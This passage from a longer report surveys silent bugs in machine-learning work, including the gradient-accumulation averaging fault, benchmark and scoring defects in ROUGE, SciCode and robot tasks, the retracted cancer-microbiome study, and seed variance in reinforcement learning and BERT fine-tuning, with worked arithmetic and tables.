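A tool that detects most planted bugs can still miss most real ones. *torchtest2*, which checks a model on one batch before training begins, detected 78% of the bugs that its developer had planted in unseen models. The developer then examined real silent bugs and found that only three of 28 from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and three of 18 from TrainCheck's published set, were of a kind the tool could detect. Most of the bugs in TrainCheck's set arise in compilers, frameworks or training on several GPUs, which a test of the model alone does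 not cover.

### The gradient-accumulation fault

The best-documented silent bug in language-model training lasted for years in several frameworks. It involved the same averaging error as the Keras last-batch bug, but it affected training itself.

Language models learn from text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token has its own loss. Training works better when every weight update draws on many texts, but these may not all fit in a GPU's memory. Gradient accumulation gets around this limit:

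1. Divide the batch into mini-batches that fit in memory.
2. Compute the loss and gradients for one mini-batch, without changing the weights.
3. Do the same for the other mini-batches, adding up the gradients.
4. Update the weights once, using the total.

The result should match an update computed from the whole batch, apart from rounding. The faulty version took the mean loss in each mini-batch and then averaged those means, which is correct only if every mini-batch has the same number of tokens.

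Suppose one mini-batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 4, and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 2. The mean loss over all 100 tokens is (10 × 4 + 90 × 2) ÷ 100 = 2.2, but averaging the two mini-batch means gives (4 + 2) ÷ 2 = 3.0. The gradients are wrong in the same way. Each token should have 1% of the weight in the update, but a token in the small mini-batch has 5% and a token in the large one has about 0.56%, a ninefold difference.

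The fault came from code for pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. It did no harm there because pretraining programs usually pack texts together until every mini-batch has the same number of tokens, which makes the two averages equal. It began to cause errors when developers reused the code for fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers of different lengths.

Daniel and Michael (2024), in *Bugs in LLM Training*, credit a researcher named Zhaofeng with discovering the fault in 2021. It remained in widely used software until October 2024, when Benjamin Marie noticed it again. Daniel and Michael, who develop the training library Unsloth, reproduced it by splitting batches of 16 texts into different numbers of mini-batches. The training loss was higher with more mini-batches. Some people had blamed rounding, but the loss curves matched when Daniel and Michael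 removed the division by token count, which pointed to the averaging as the cause.

They also offer a proof that the faulty loss is always too high, but the proof assumes that every text has the same total loss regardless of length, which need not be true of real texts. If a 10-token text had a mean loss of 2 and a 90-token text had a mean loss of 4, the faulty program would report 3.0, which is lower than the correct figure of 3.8.

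Hugging Face, a company whose Transformers library is a standard tool for language models, published a fix the next day. The corrected program first counts the tokens in all the mini-batches, then adds up the losses and divides by the token count. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (muellerzr, 2024), by a member of the Transformers team, compares the versions on a small model. The faulty loss curve was close to the correct one, which helps to explain why so few people noticed the bug. After the fix, the curves agreed to about five decimal places. The same fault occurs when several GPUs each average their own share of a batch. Correcting it completely requires the GPUs to exchange token counts, which takes extra time.

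People disagreed about whether to call this a bug. Daniel and Michael described it as an issue that harmed everyone's training. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) agreed that the correct loss divides by the total number of tokens, but said the old behaviour was "mostly a default that should be updated by the end-user". PyTorch's defenders said much the same about the data-loader seeding fault.

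The old code counted every example equally only when each mini-batch held one example. In that case it has a stronger defence, because a researcher may legitimately want to stop long answers from dominating training. With larger mini-batches, the code still gave each mini-batch equal weight, however many examples it held. Suppose the 90 tokens in the example above are nine answers of 10 tokens each, all with a mean loss of 2. Counting all ten answers equally gives (4 + 9 × 2) ÷ 10 = 2.2, but the old code still gives 3.0. Researchers usually choose the mini-batch size to suit their GPU's memory, so two researchers with the same data and otherwise the same settings could have trained towards different goals because one had a larger GPU, and neither would have known to report it.

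Daniel and Michael measured how far the trained weights ended up from those of a run without accumulation. The distance grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of mini-batches increased, compared with about 0.007 that they attribute to rounding. The fault therefore altered the models, but these measurements don't establish whether it made them worse at any task.

### A framework bug that changed published conclusions

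*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies that have traced a framework bug to a wrong conclusion in published papers. In the standard way to teach a language model to solve mathematics problems, the model first learns from worked solutions (fine-tuning), then practises on problems and receives a reward for correct answers (reinforcement learning). Several recent papers had reported better results from mixing the two stages, but two bugs had weakened the baselines in some of those papers.

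One bug was the averaging fault, in a framework called OpenRLHF. The other was in a DeepSpeed option that saves GPU memory by keeping part of the work of the optimizer, the code that updates the weights, on the CPU. From September 2024, when a batch consisted of several mini-batches, this option passed on the gradients from only the first. With eight mini-batches, seven-eighths of the batch would have had no effect on the weights.

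Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned a model with seven billion weights, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with and without each fix. They trained every version three times and averaged its scores on six benchmarks:

| Fine-tuning program | Average score | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 | 0.8 |
| Averaging fault fixed | 49.1 | 0.9 |
| DeepSpeed bug fixed | 53.4 | 0.4 |
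| Both fixed | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| verl, an independent framework | 53.8 | 0.1 |

The DeepSpeed bug caused most of the drop in scores. The averaging bug lowered them by less than a point, about as much as scores vary between runs, so its effect on the final model may have been slight. The repaired program closely matches verl, which is good evidence that the repairs are correct.

The bugs distorted the comparison because they affected only the baseline, which was fine-tuned in the faulty software. The new mixed methods ran in verl, which does not use DeepSpeed. With a correct baseline, the ranking reversed. The standard two-stage approach averaged 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, while the best of five mixed methods averaged 53.2. On another model, Llama-3.1-8B, the standard approach scored 43.7 and the best mixed method 21.5.

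Bugs caused only part of this reversal. The best mixed method on Qwen came from a paper whose baseline was weak because it was fine-tuned with a learning rate ten times lower than the others used. When Limozin and colleagues copied those settings in bug-free software, the baseline lost 5.5 points, about as much as it lost from the two bugs together. For two of the other methods, they could not confirm which software settings the original teams had used for the baseline.

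The mixed methods may still have some value, because one of them kept a small lead over the standard approach on tests of science and general knowledge (62.5 to 59.9). Nobody has reported whether mixing the stages helps a model that has already been fine-tuned correctly.

DeepSpeed's developers have accepted a fix for the optimizer bug. verl's developers corrected the averaging fault in November 2025, but in April 2026 it was still present in OpenRLHF and in another framework, Llama-Factory. Limozin and colleagues also list seven other methods for combining the two stages whose baselines may need the same check.

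## Benchmark and evaluation faults found after publication

Researchers share test data and scoring programs, so one fault in a benchmark can put wrong scores into many papers. Such faults have raised some scores and lowered others, and most of those described here went unreported for at least two years.

### Faults in scoring software

ROUGE is a family of automatic scores for machine-written summaries, in use since 2004. It counts how many words or phrases a program's summary shares with a person's. If the person wrote "the cats slept" and the program wrote "the cat slept", two of the person's three words match, for a score of 0.67. If the scoring software first strips word endings, all three match and the score is 1.0. Either setting is reasonable, but scores from papers that used different settings are not comparable.

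In *Rogue Scores* (2023), Max Grusky reviewed more than two thousand papers that reported ROUGE scores. Most omitted settings needed to reproduce the scores. Many researchers had also used third-party packages instead of the original program, and some of these packages had bugs that made the scores wrong. Grusky estimated that thousands of papers used faulty packages. Few papers name their scoring software, so nobody can identify all the wrong scores or tell which conclusions would hold if the scores were corrected. A comparison is safer if the researchers scored every method with the same package than if they copied the baseline's score from an earlier paper.

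*SparseTSF* (2024), a paper on a very small forecasting model, traces a testing fault in forecasting research to the code for Informer, a 2021 model. Programs usually test a forecasting model in batches, and the last batch is often smaller than the rest because the test cases do not divide evenly. Informer's code discarded this incomplete batch, and later researchers built on that code.

Discarding the last batch may have begun as a way to avoid the averaging mistake behind the Keras loss bug. *XCTFormer* (2026) explains that many older programs dropped a small last batch so that it would not get too much weight, when they could have kept it and weighted each batch by its size.

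The amount of test data lost depends on the batch size. ETTh1, a common benchmark of hourly readings from an electricity transformer, has a four-month test period of about 2,880 hours. A model that forecasts 96 hours at a time therefore has 2,880 − 96 + 1 = 2,785 test cases. With batches of 32, the last batch holds one case, and the program drops only that case. With batches of 1,024, the last batch holds 737 cases, so the program drops more than a quarter of the test.

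The batch size affected which test cases were discarded, and therefore the score. *SparseTSF* reports that large batches significantly improved results on ETTh1 and the related dataset ETTh2, but made little difference on other datasets. The discarded cases must have been harder than average. They were probably the latest ones, since test programs usually process cases in time order.

The developers of FITS, another small model, and of the TFB benchmark documented the fault, and corrected comparisons had appeared by May 2024. *SparseTSF* compared its model with baselines that the FITS team had rerun after the fix, and found that its main conclusion held. *PSformer* (2024) corrected two rival models, PatchTST and PDF. PDF clearly beat PatchTST, and the paper's own model had only a small lead over PDF. For a third rival, Time-LLM, the paper used the published scores even though Time-LLM's code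 had the same fault.

The fault persisted in some code after it was discovered. In *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*, Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026) checked 16 official code repositories in September 2026. Six still left out some test cases by default, though one of these had not changed since before the bug report. The developers of another, xPatch, kept the old setting to match published baselines and directed users to separate results without it. Correcting a benchmark makes new scores incomparable with old ones, so researchers have a reason to leave a known fault in place.

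Ait Yahia and colleagues also compared reported model sizes, which matter because these models are promoted mainly for being small. Three papers reported 462, 10,500 and 133,600 adjustable weights for FITS on the same dataset. Differences in forecast length account for less than a twofold difference in size. Other settings may explain more, but the papers do not state them.

### Microbes in tumours

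In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020) reported that most major types of cancer had a distinctive mix of microbes, detectable in tumours and in blood, but the claim did not hold up. They had searched for microbes in DNA and RNA from patients with 33 types of cancer, and most of their models identified cancers with 95 to 100% accuracy. *Nature* published the paper, which helped to launch a biotech company, Micronoma.

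Gihawi, Ge and colleagues became suspicious because many of the models relied on microbes that made no sense in human disease, including some known only from the sea or from extreme environments (*Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, 2023). Steven Salzberg, the team's senior member, told Retraction Watch that the most important microbe for identifying one adrenal cancer was a virus that infects shrimp (*All authors agree to retraction of Nature article*, 2024).

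When the team reanalysed the data, it found two errors. The first was in counting the microbes:

1. A sequencing machine reads genetic material in short pieces, called reads. Poore and colleagues kept the reads that had not matched the human genome.
2. That matching is imperfect. In the three cancer types that Gihawi and colleagues checked, an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample remained.
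3. Poore and colleagues compared the remaining reads with a database of 59,974 microbial genomes. Many of these were unfinished drafts, and drafts often contain stretches of human DNA mislabelled as bacterial.
4. The database did not include the human genome, so the program assigned many human reads to bacteria.

To test this explanation, Gihawi and colleagues compared reads from one bladder tumour with a database of *Streptococcus* genomes alone. More than 1.4 million read pairs matched. When they added the human genome to the database, 10,792 pairs still matched *Streptococcus*. Across 156 bladder samples, the original paper had reported an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* reads, and the recount found an average of 36. Their larger recount, *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, covered 5,734 samples and found that the original counts were often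 more than 1,000 times too high.

Inflated counts only partly explain why the models were so accurate. The second error came when Poore and colleagues normalised the counts, adjusting them to remove differences between laboratories and batches of samples. This step gave some cancers distinctive values. None of the 79 adrenal tumours had a single read from the shrimp virus, yet after normalisation 71 of them had exactly the same value, 3.078874655. Only 77 of the other samples, out of more than 17,000, had a value that low. A rule based on this value alone would find 90% of the adrenal tumours. About half the samples it picked out would not be adrenal tumours, but a model can combine many such values.

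Gihawi and colleagues then ran a check similar to the random-noise simulation described earlier. They selected samples and microbes for which every original count was zero, so the counts could not distinguish one cancer from another. They replaced the zeros with the normalised values and ran the original classification code. The median model correctly identified 94% of samples of its target cancer and ruled out 90% of the others. For 14 of 32 cancer types, the new model's AUC was at least as high as the published model's.

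This check may have a weakness, because some normalisation methods express each count relative to the other microbes in the sample. A zero can then become a different number in each sample and carry real information about those other microbes. Austin and Korem made a similar argument in 2025. Salzberg (2025) answered in *Reply to Austin and Korem* that they had misstated the critique, which rested on two errors in the study. Even if the normalisation argument is right, the study is still unsound, because the counts of the other microbes were also badly wrong.

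Nobody has established exactly how the normalisation went wrong. Gihawi and colleagues suspected that it had used the cancer labels, which would be data leakage. In a comment on Retraction Watch's article, Aaron Thomason proposed a coding fault instead, reporting that the original code had marked 191 microbes for removal before normalisation but that 58 of them, including the shrimp virus, had stayed in.

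The original group defended its findings in February 2024 in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, writing that its new analyses validated the original conclusion. *Nature*'s editors asked experts to review the dispute and retracted the original paper on 26 June 2024, with the agreement of all its authors. By then, other papers had cited it 610 times.

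Citations overstate how many results the errors affected, since a paper can cite another without relying on it, but more than a dozen studies had reused the data. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin had used it to predict how patients would fare. After the retraction, they reran their analysis and could not reproduce their results. *Retraction Note* withdrew their paper too, in 2025 according to a later review, *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*.

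The evidence that nearly every cancer has its own microbial signature did not hold up, but individual microbes can still cause cancer. The evidence on human papillomavirus in cervical cancer and *Helicobacter pylori* in stomach cancer is older and does not depend on this dataset.

### Benchmarks that rejected correct answers

The errors in the cancer research made models look better than they were. Benchmark errors can also make good models score poorly, and researchers may be slower to question a low score on a task they expect to be hard.

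Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Faster and Better?*, found faults of both kinds in tests of robot control. They studied models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements, and methods that speed up these models by approximating some of the computation. These approximations should not improve a robot's performance, but on some simulated tasks the faster versions had higher success rates than the original model. To see what the robots had done, Chen and colleagues plotted each object's path against the region where the benchmark's checker accepts it.

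Researchers found 22 bugs across seven benchmarks. In one task, a robot had to put a shoe on a mat, but the checker also required the toe to point in a particular direction, which the instruction never mentioned. A faster version of one model tended to copy the direction from its training examples, while the original sometimes put the shoe on the mat facing the other way and failed. In another task, the robot was told to turn on a stove, but the checker required the stove to be off, because the program had taken the instruction from an outdated filename. Other bugs helped the robot. One benchmark could choose the same kitchen counter as both start and destination, so the task was already complete before the robot moved.

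The table gives success rates on four of the tasks, in percent:

| Task | Original model, before fix | Original model, after fix | Best faster version, before fix | Best faster version, after fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place shoe | 65 | 74 | 68 | 69 |
| Rotate QR code | 56 | 66 | 60 | 62 |
| Select mahjong tile | 18 | 35 | 14 | 20 |
| LIBERO-PRO "Spatial-Task" | 0.4 | 53.2 | 0.6 | 52.8 |

The last row shows the most dramatic change but is weak evidence about the ranking. Chen and colleagues highlight that the original model moved from last to first, but the fix raised all four versions from below 1% to between 52 and 53%. Scores on this task come in steps of 0.2 points, which suggests 500 trials. With that many trials, chance alone typically moves a score of 53% by about two points, so a lead of 0.4 points is not evidence that one version is better.

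The shoe task is more informative, because the fix added nine points to the original model and only one to each faster version. The overall pattern is also fairly persuasive, since the original model was the sole leader in two of the ten tasks listed by Chen and colleagues before the fixes were made, and led or tied in all ten afterwards. But they began with tasks where the faster versions looked suspiciously good, so they were more likely to find bugs that had hurt the original model.

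Chen and colleagues separate these bugs from flaws in a benchmark's design, where the code does what its programmers intended but the test is unrealistic. For example, one simulated hammer weighed 1 gram, while a real one weighs about 600 grams. With realistic masses, the original model's success rate on the hammer task fell from 79% to 27%, and the faster versions' rates fell from 82–87% to 19–22%. The original model went from last to first, this time by a clearer margin.

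SciCode, a 2024 benchmark, had even more faults that lowered scores. It tests whether language models can write code for research problems in fields such as physics and chemistry. Each problem has several steps, and a program compares the output of each step with a stored answer. By mid-2026, the strongest models were all solving around 60% of steps, and one new model only matched its predecessor. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) suspected that the benchmark was at fault and checked all 65 of its test problems in *SciCode-Verified*.

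Hu and colleagues found 263 benchmark defects. They fixed 262 and dropped one problem that had no unique answer. Of the 262, 192 could cause the grading program to reject a correct solution, eight made a test too easy to pass, and the other 62 did neither. One stored answer had the wrong sign, and another test demanded more precision than ordinary computer arithmetic can provide. In another case, the instructions left a choice of sign open, but the program accepted only one. Hu and colleagues judged that recognising 150 of the 192 required specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics.

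The 192 defects affected 155 of the 287 steps in the remaining 64 problems. A model has to pass every step to solve a problem, and only six problems had none of these defects. If the defects had always caused correct answers to be rejected, a perfect model would have passed 46% of the steps and solved 9% of the problems. Before the corrections, twelve leading models passed 45 to 60% of the steps and solved 9 to 27% of the problems. After the corrections, they passed 84 to 98% of the steps and solved 69 to 92% of the problems.

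The ranking also changed considerably. Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first to sixth by problems solved, and Kimi K3 fell from first to tenth by steps passed. On either measure, the correlation between the old and new rankings is only about 0.3, where 1 would mean the same order. Much of the old order was probably chance, because the defects had hidden most of the real differences between the models. Eleven of the twelve models had solved between 10 and 17 problems, and most of the scores come from a single run.

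Hu and colleagues reviewed all the corrections themselves, so an outside team might disagree with some of them. Some of the gain could come from the clearer instructions, which now state choices that a model previously had to guess. Hu and colleagues argue that stating these choices leaves the scientific difficulty unchanged. For the four models they examined in detail, they traced each of the 164 newly passed steps to a documented correction.

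Repairs can introduce new silent bugs. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, built a program to test whether changes in wording affect models' scores on safety benchmarks. While fixing one fault, they wrote a new scoring function that looked only at the words to which the model assigned the highest probabilities. If none of the possible answers was among these words, the function treated them all as impossible, and the measured effect of a change in wording became exactly zero. This result could be mistaken for evidence that the benchmark was perfectly stable. The team noticed the bug only because it inspected the underlying probabilities after the rerun.

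### When a fault changes the ranking

A method's reported score is *s* + *b*, where *s* is its score under a correct test and *b* is the error that the fault adds. If method A is better than method B, the fault reverses their order only when B's error exceeds A's by more than the true gap, or *b*(B) − *b*(A) > *s*(A) − *s*(B). A fault that adds one point to B's score and nothing to A's therefore reverses any true lead of less than one point.

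Researchers had used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to compare image classifiers for years, and this repeated use of one test set raised the concern that they had tuned their models to it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test set, but the models stayed in largely the same order, and improvements on the old test set corresponded to slightly larger improvements on the new one.

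Newer ImageNet models kept most of their lead on fresh test images, which suggests that tuning to the old test set did not produce most of the progress. Recht and colleagues concluded that scores fell because the new images were slightly harder. ImageNet is therefore more a case of a changed test than of a corrected bug, but it is good evidence that a benchmark's absolute scores can be unreliable even when its ranking of models holds.

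Where the order did change, the fault usually interacted with something that differed between the methods. The shoe checker rewarded models that copied the training examples. The civil-war leak favoured complex models. The time-series fault depended on batch size, which researchers choose separately for each model. This fault could easily affect the order because the leading small models are so close. In one comparison on ETTh1, three had average errors of 0.403, 0.404 and 0.406.

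Rankings also become unreliable when researchers score methods on different versions of a test. On ETTh1, a researcher who fixes the time-series loader but copies older baseline scores gives the baselines an advantage, while one who keeps the fault and compares with corrected baselines favors their own method.

Contamination can affect old and new models differently. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) searched two software-repair benchmarks for contaminated tasks, whose correct repairs had probably been in a model's training data. When they removed these tasks, the success rates of the ten leading entries on medium-difficulty tasks fell by more than 20% of their original value. The drop shrank from 40% for 2023 entries to 5% for 2025 entries. If contamination caused the drop, it inflated older models' scores more and made progress look slower than it was. However, the scores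 before and after removal cover different sets of tasks, and the removed tasks may also have been easier for other reasons.

A stable ranking is little help when the claim concerns a single score. The cancer paper claimed that microbes could identify tumours, and whether the errors affected all its models equally made no difference to that claim. The same is true of claims that a model is accurate enough to use or that a task is beyond current systems. Even if SciCode had ranked models correctly, its faults would have misled anyone who used its scores to judge what models could do.

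### Years from introduction to discovery

The table shows the time from each fault's first appearance to the first published report that described it. It also includes the civil-war data and the gradient-accumulation fault from earlier sections.

| Case | Fault introduced | Fault reported | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil-war data | 2016 | 2023 | 7 |
| Cancer microbiome | March 2020 | October 2023 | 3.6 |
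| Time-series test loader | 2021 | By May 2024 | About 3 |
| SciCode | 2024 | 2026 | 2 |
| Robot benchmarks | 2023 to 2026 | 2026 | 0 to 3 |
| ROUGE packages | Various dates after 2004 | 2023 | Unknown, at most 19 |
| Gradient accumulation | 2021 or earlier | 2021, and again in October 2024 | Unknown; 3 between the two reports |

A first report does not always lead to a correction, as the gradient-accumulation fault showed. SciCode's users had posted complaints that some tests were too strict and that some stored solutions failed their own tests, but nobody had published a check of every problem.

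The figures probably understate how long such faults last, because the table includes only faults that have already been found. A benchmark released in 2025 cannot yet have a fault that took five years to find, and a fault from 2016 that someone will discover in 2030 is missing. The number and age of the faults still hidden are unknown. The known cases are also skewed towards faults that produced odd results, like the leaks that reviewers found because a score looked too high.

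## Repeated runs with different seeds and implementations

Two runs of the same machine-learning method usually give different scores, even if the code is correct. This variation can hide a small fault, because a slightly faulty program may score within the range of a correct one. Researchers can also mistake the effects of a fault for ordinary variation, as happened with BERT, an early language model from Google.

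### What changes between runs

A seed typically determines a model's initial weights, the order of the training data, and often the data split. After training, language models usually choose each word of an answer partly at random, so researchers can repeat either the whole training or only the test. Repeating only the test takes much less computation, but it does not show how much the score would change if they trained the model again.

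Two runs with the same seed can still give different results. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different graphics processors and software versions can add numbers in different orders. A difference this small can change which word a language model picks, which may change everything it writes afterwards.

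Results also depend on programming choices that papers do not mention. Running one program many times with different seeds averages out random variation, but not the effect of these choices, which are the same in every run.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the program being trained, called an agent, takes actions that affect the data it learns from later, so small early differences can grow during training.

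Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained an agent ten times to make a simulated cheetah run, changing only the seed. They then divided the runs into two groups of five. The groups differed significantly in a statistical test (p = 0.0016), although both had used the same method. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and some will nearly always look significant, so the example shows that such a result can occur but not that it is common. Small groups were normal at the time. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

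Henderson and colleagues also compared three implementations of the same algorithm, TRPO, using the same settings. On the cheetah task, the implementations' average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205. The gap between the first and the others is too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the gap between the other two.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, examined PPO, an algorithm designed to improve on TRPO. Researchers had credited its success to "clipping", a rule meant to limit how much each update changes the agent's behaviour. The standard PPO program also contained nine other features that the original paper barely described or left out, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. Engstrom and colleagues ran both algorithms with and without features of this kind, training at least 80 agents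 for each score in the table:

| Program | Walker2d task | Hopper task | Humanoid task |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, plain | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with extra features | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO, plain | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with extra features | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

The standard PPO program has extra features that plain TRPO lacks, and it scores 18 to 38% higher. When both programs have these features, PPO leads by 8% on one task and 2% on another, and loses clearly on the third. A researcher who made only the first comparison would report correct scores but credit the wrong part of the program for the improvement.

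Even this careful study had a bug in its first versions of PPO and TRPO. Engstrom et al. thank a colleague in their acknowledgements for finding it.

### The best of ten runs

Henderson and colleagues note that some researchers report only their best few runs. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten independent runs has an even chance of scoring more than 1.50 standard deviations above the mean, because each run has a 0.933 probability of falling below that level and 0.933^10 is about 0.5. The best run's average score is slightly higher, at about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

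If a method averages 70% and its runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will score about 71.5% on average. The advantage grows slowly with more runs, reaching about 1.87 standard deviations for 20 runs and 2.5 for 100. The same kind of luck raised scores when Roth picked the best of ten seeds in the leakage experiments.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher runs each of two methods *n* times, and both have a standard deviation of *σ* between runs. The difference between their averages has a standard error of *σ*√(2/*n*). In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true difference *d* must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Solving for *n* gives:

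*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*σ*/*d*)²

To detect a difference of 0.5 points when runs vary by 1 point, a researcher needs about 63 runs of each method (2 × 7.84 × 4 = 62.7). Detecting a difference of 1 point takes only 16 runs of each, while 0.25 points takes 251. With five runs of each method, the chance of detecting a real half-point difference is little more than 10%.

Fewer runs are enough if the two methods share some sources of random variation. For example, a researcher can test both on the same data splits and compare them split by split, which cancels out the effect of an unusually easy or hard split.

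Seeds can matter even for simple models with small variation. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth found that changing the seed changed which algorithm appeared better 10.4% of the time.

### Small reasoning benchmarks

Many papers on language models measure progress with short mathematics competitions, where luck has a large effect on scores. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models with 20 seeds each. Two of its three benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, have only 30 and 40 problems, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 or 2.5 points. The paper describes the standard deviation between seeds as 5 to 15 points, but in its detailed results for these short competitions, the standard deviation is mostly between 2 and 9.

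One of the models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion weights, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. If it had the same chance of solving every problem, the standard deviation would be about 8 points. The real figure is lower because the model solves some problems almost every time and others almost never.

*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with three seeds. On one competition it scored 20.4%, 21.7% and 27.1%, even though each score was an average over eight attempts at every problem. Its average over four competitions varied much less, from 34.0% to 35.3%, because good luck on one competition tends to offset bad luck on another.

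Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran the same models on five computer clusters. On AIME 2024, one model's average score differed by up to 8 points between clusters and another's by up to 6. Hardware may not explain all of this, because with a standard deviation of 6 points and ten runs per cluster, the best and worst of five clusters would typically differ by about 4 points by chance alone.

They found that the testing software had a smaller effect. One model scored 26.6% with both programs they compared, while another scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. These averages come from only three seeds, so the second model's gap could also be chance.

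The team then retested models that other researchers had improved with reinforcement learning. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points over the small DeepSeek model. In the retest, the three Open-RS models averaged between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the DeepSeek model, and none was significantly better. Another model, DeepScaleR, kept a real advantage, averaging 37.0%. But a researcher who ran the DeepSeek model ten times and reported only the best score would expect about 36% (28.7 + 1.54 × 4.8), almost as high as DeepScaleR's average.

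Some gains from reinforcement learning were much larger than the noise. One method raised a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems, where runs differed by less than a percentage point. Hochlehnert and colleagues did not retrain the models, so their retests covered only the randomness in testing. A method's good or bad result could still be due to one lucky or unlucky training run.

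### Understated baselines

A new method can also appear to work because researchers tested the original model badly. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models. In most, the reported score for the original model was well below the score from its developers or standardised tests. In several, the model scored lower after the new training than the original did when tested properly.

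A model's mathematics score can be too low because the prompts are unsuitable, a limit on answer length cuts off the reasoning, or the scoring program marks correct answers as wrong. If training mainly teaches the model to give its answers in the expected format, its score will rise without its mathematics improving.

One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 after training with random rewards. The paper gave the original model's score as about 49%, so the trained model reached about 70%. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured the original model at 64.3%, which would reduce the gain to about 6 points.

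That subtraction assumes that better testing would not also raise the trained model's score. If it added 15 points to both scores, the gain would still be 21.4 points. Chandak and colleagues could not check this because, as far as they knew, none of the teams had released their trained models. Their critique shows that the papers' evidence is inadequate, but it does not prove that the methods failed. It is also not fully independent of the standardised tests it relies on, because Prabhu worked on both.

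The original paper found that random rewards often failed to help other model families, such as Llama 3, which suggests that the results depend on something particular to Qwen. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines several surprising claims of this kind and attributes the conflicting conclusions to how well a model already suits the task.

### The missing correction in BERT's optimizer

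Fine-tuning the larger version of BERT on small datasets often failed. Some seeds produced a good model, while others produced one no better than guessing. Researchers blamed the small datasets, or thought the model was forgetting what it had learned earlier. A common remedy was to fine-tune with many seeds and keep the model that did best on validation data.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, traced much of the problem to the optimizer. BERT used a version of a standard optimizer called Adam, which works as follows:

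1. Keep a running average of the gradients, *m*, and another of the squared gradients, *v*. Both start at zero.
2. At step *t*, divide *m* by 1 − 0.9^*t* and *v* by 1 − 0.999^*t*. This corrects the averages, which are too small at first because they started at zero.
3. Change each weight by an amount proportional to *m*/√*v*.

BERT's code left out the second step. Early in training, *v* is much further below its proper value than *m* is, so dividing by √*v* makes the changes too large by a factor of (1 − 0.9^*t*)/√(1 − 0.999^*t*). This factor starts at 3.2, peaks at about 6.6 around the twelfth training step, and then falls slowly towards 1. BERT's training recipe begins with a very low learning rate, which reduces the harm from the first training steps but not from later ones.

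The error affects small datasets most because training ends while the changes to the model are still much too large. The RTE dataset has about 2,500 examples, which test whether one sentence follows from another. Three passes through it in batches of 32 take about 234 steps, and the changes at the end are still 2.2 times as large as they should be. Zhang and colleagues found that restoring the correction made no difference to performance on a much larger dataset.

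Researchers fine-tuned BERT with 50 seeds on each of four small datasets, with and without a correction that BERT's version of the optimizer had omitted. Without the correction, 48% of the runs on RTE had an accuracy below 55%, close to guessing. Restoring it greatly reduced the variation between runs. Several widely used libraries had copied BERT's version of the optimizer, including Hugging Face's Transformers, which changed its default in July 2019.

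In separate work, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020, *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*) restored the correction and trained for 20 passes through the data instead of three. The table gives their results over 25 seeds. Each task has its own metric, scaled here to a maximum of 100.

| Task | Original recipe: mean (standard deviation) | Original recipe: best run | New recipe: mean (standard deviation) | New recipe: best run |
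|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.9 (4.5) | 67.5 | 67.3 (2.7) | 71.1 |
| MRPC | 84.0 (3.9) | 91.2 | 90.3 (0.8) | 91.7 |
| CoLA | 45.6 (25.6) | 64.6 | 62.1 (1.8) | 65.3 |

The mean score rose by 6 points on MRPC and 16 on CoLA, but the best run hardly improved on either. A researcher who kept only the best of many runs would have seen little evidence of a problem. The large standard deviation across runs was a sign of one, but researchers had come to accept it as a property of the model.

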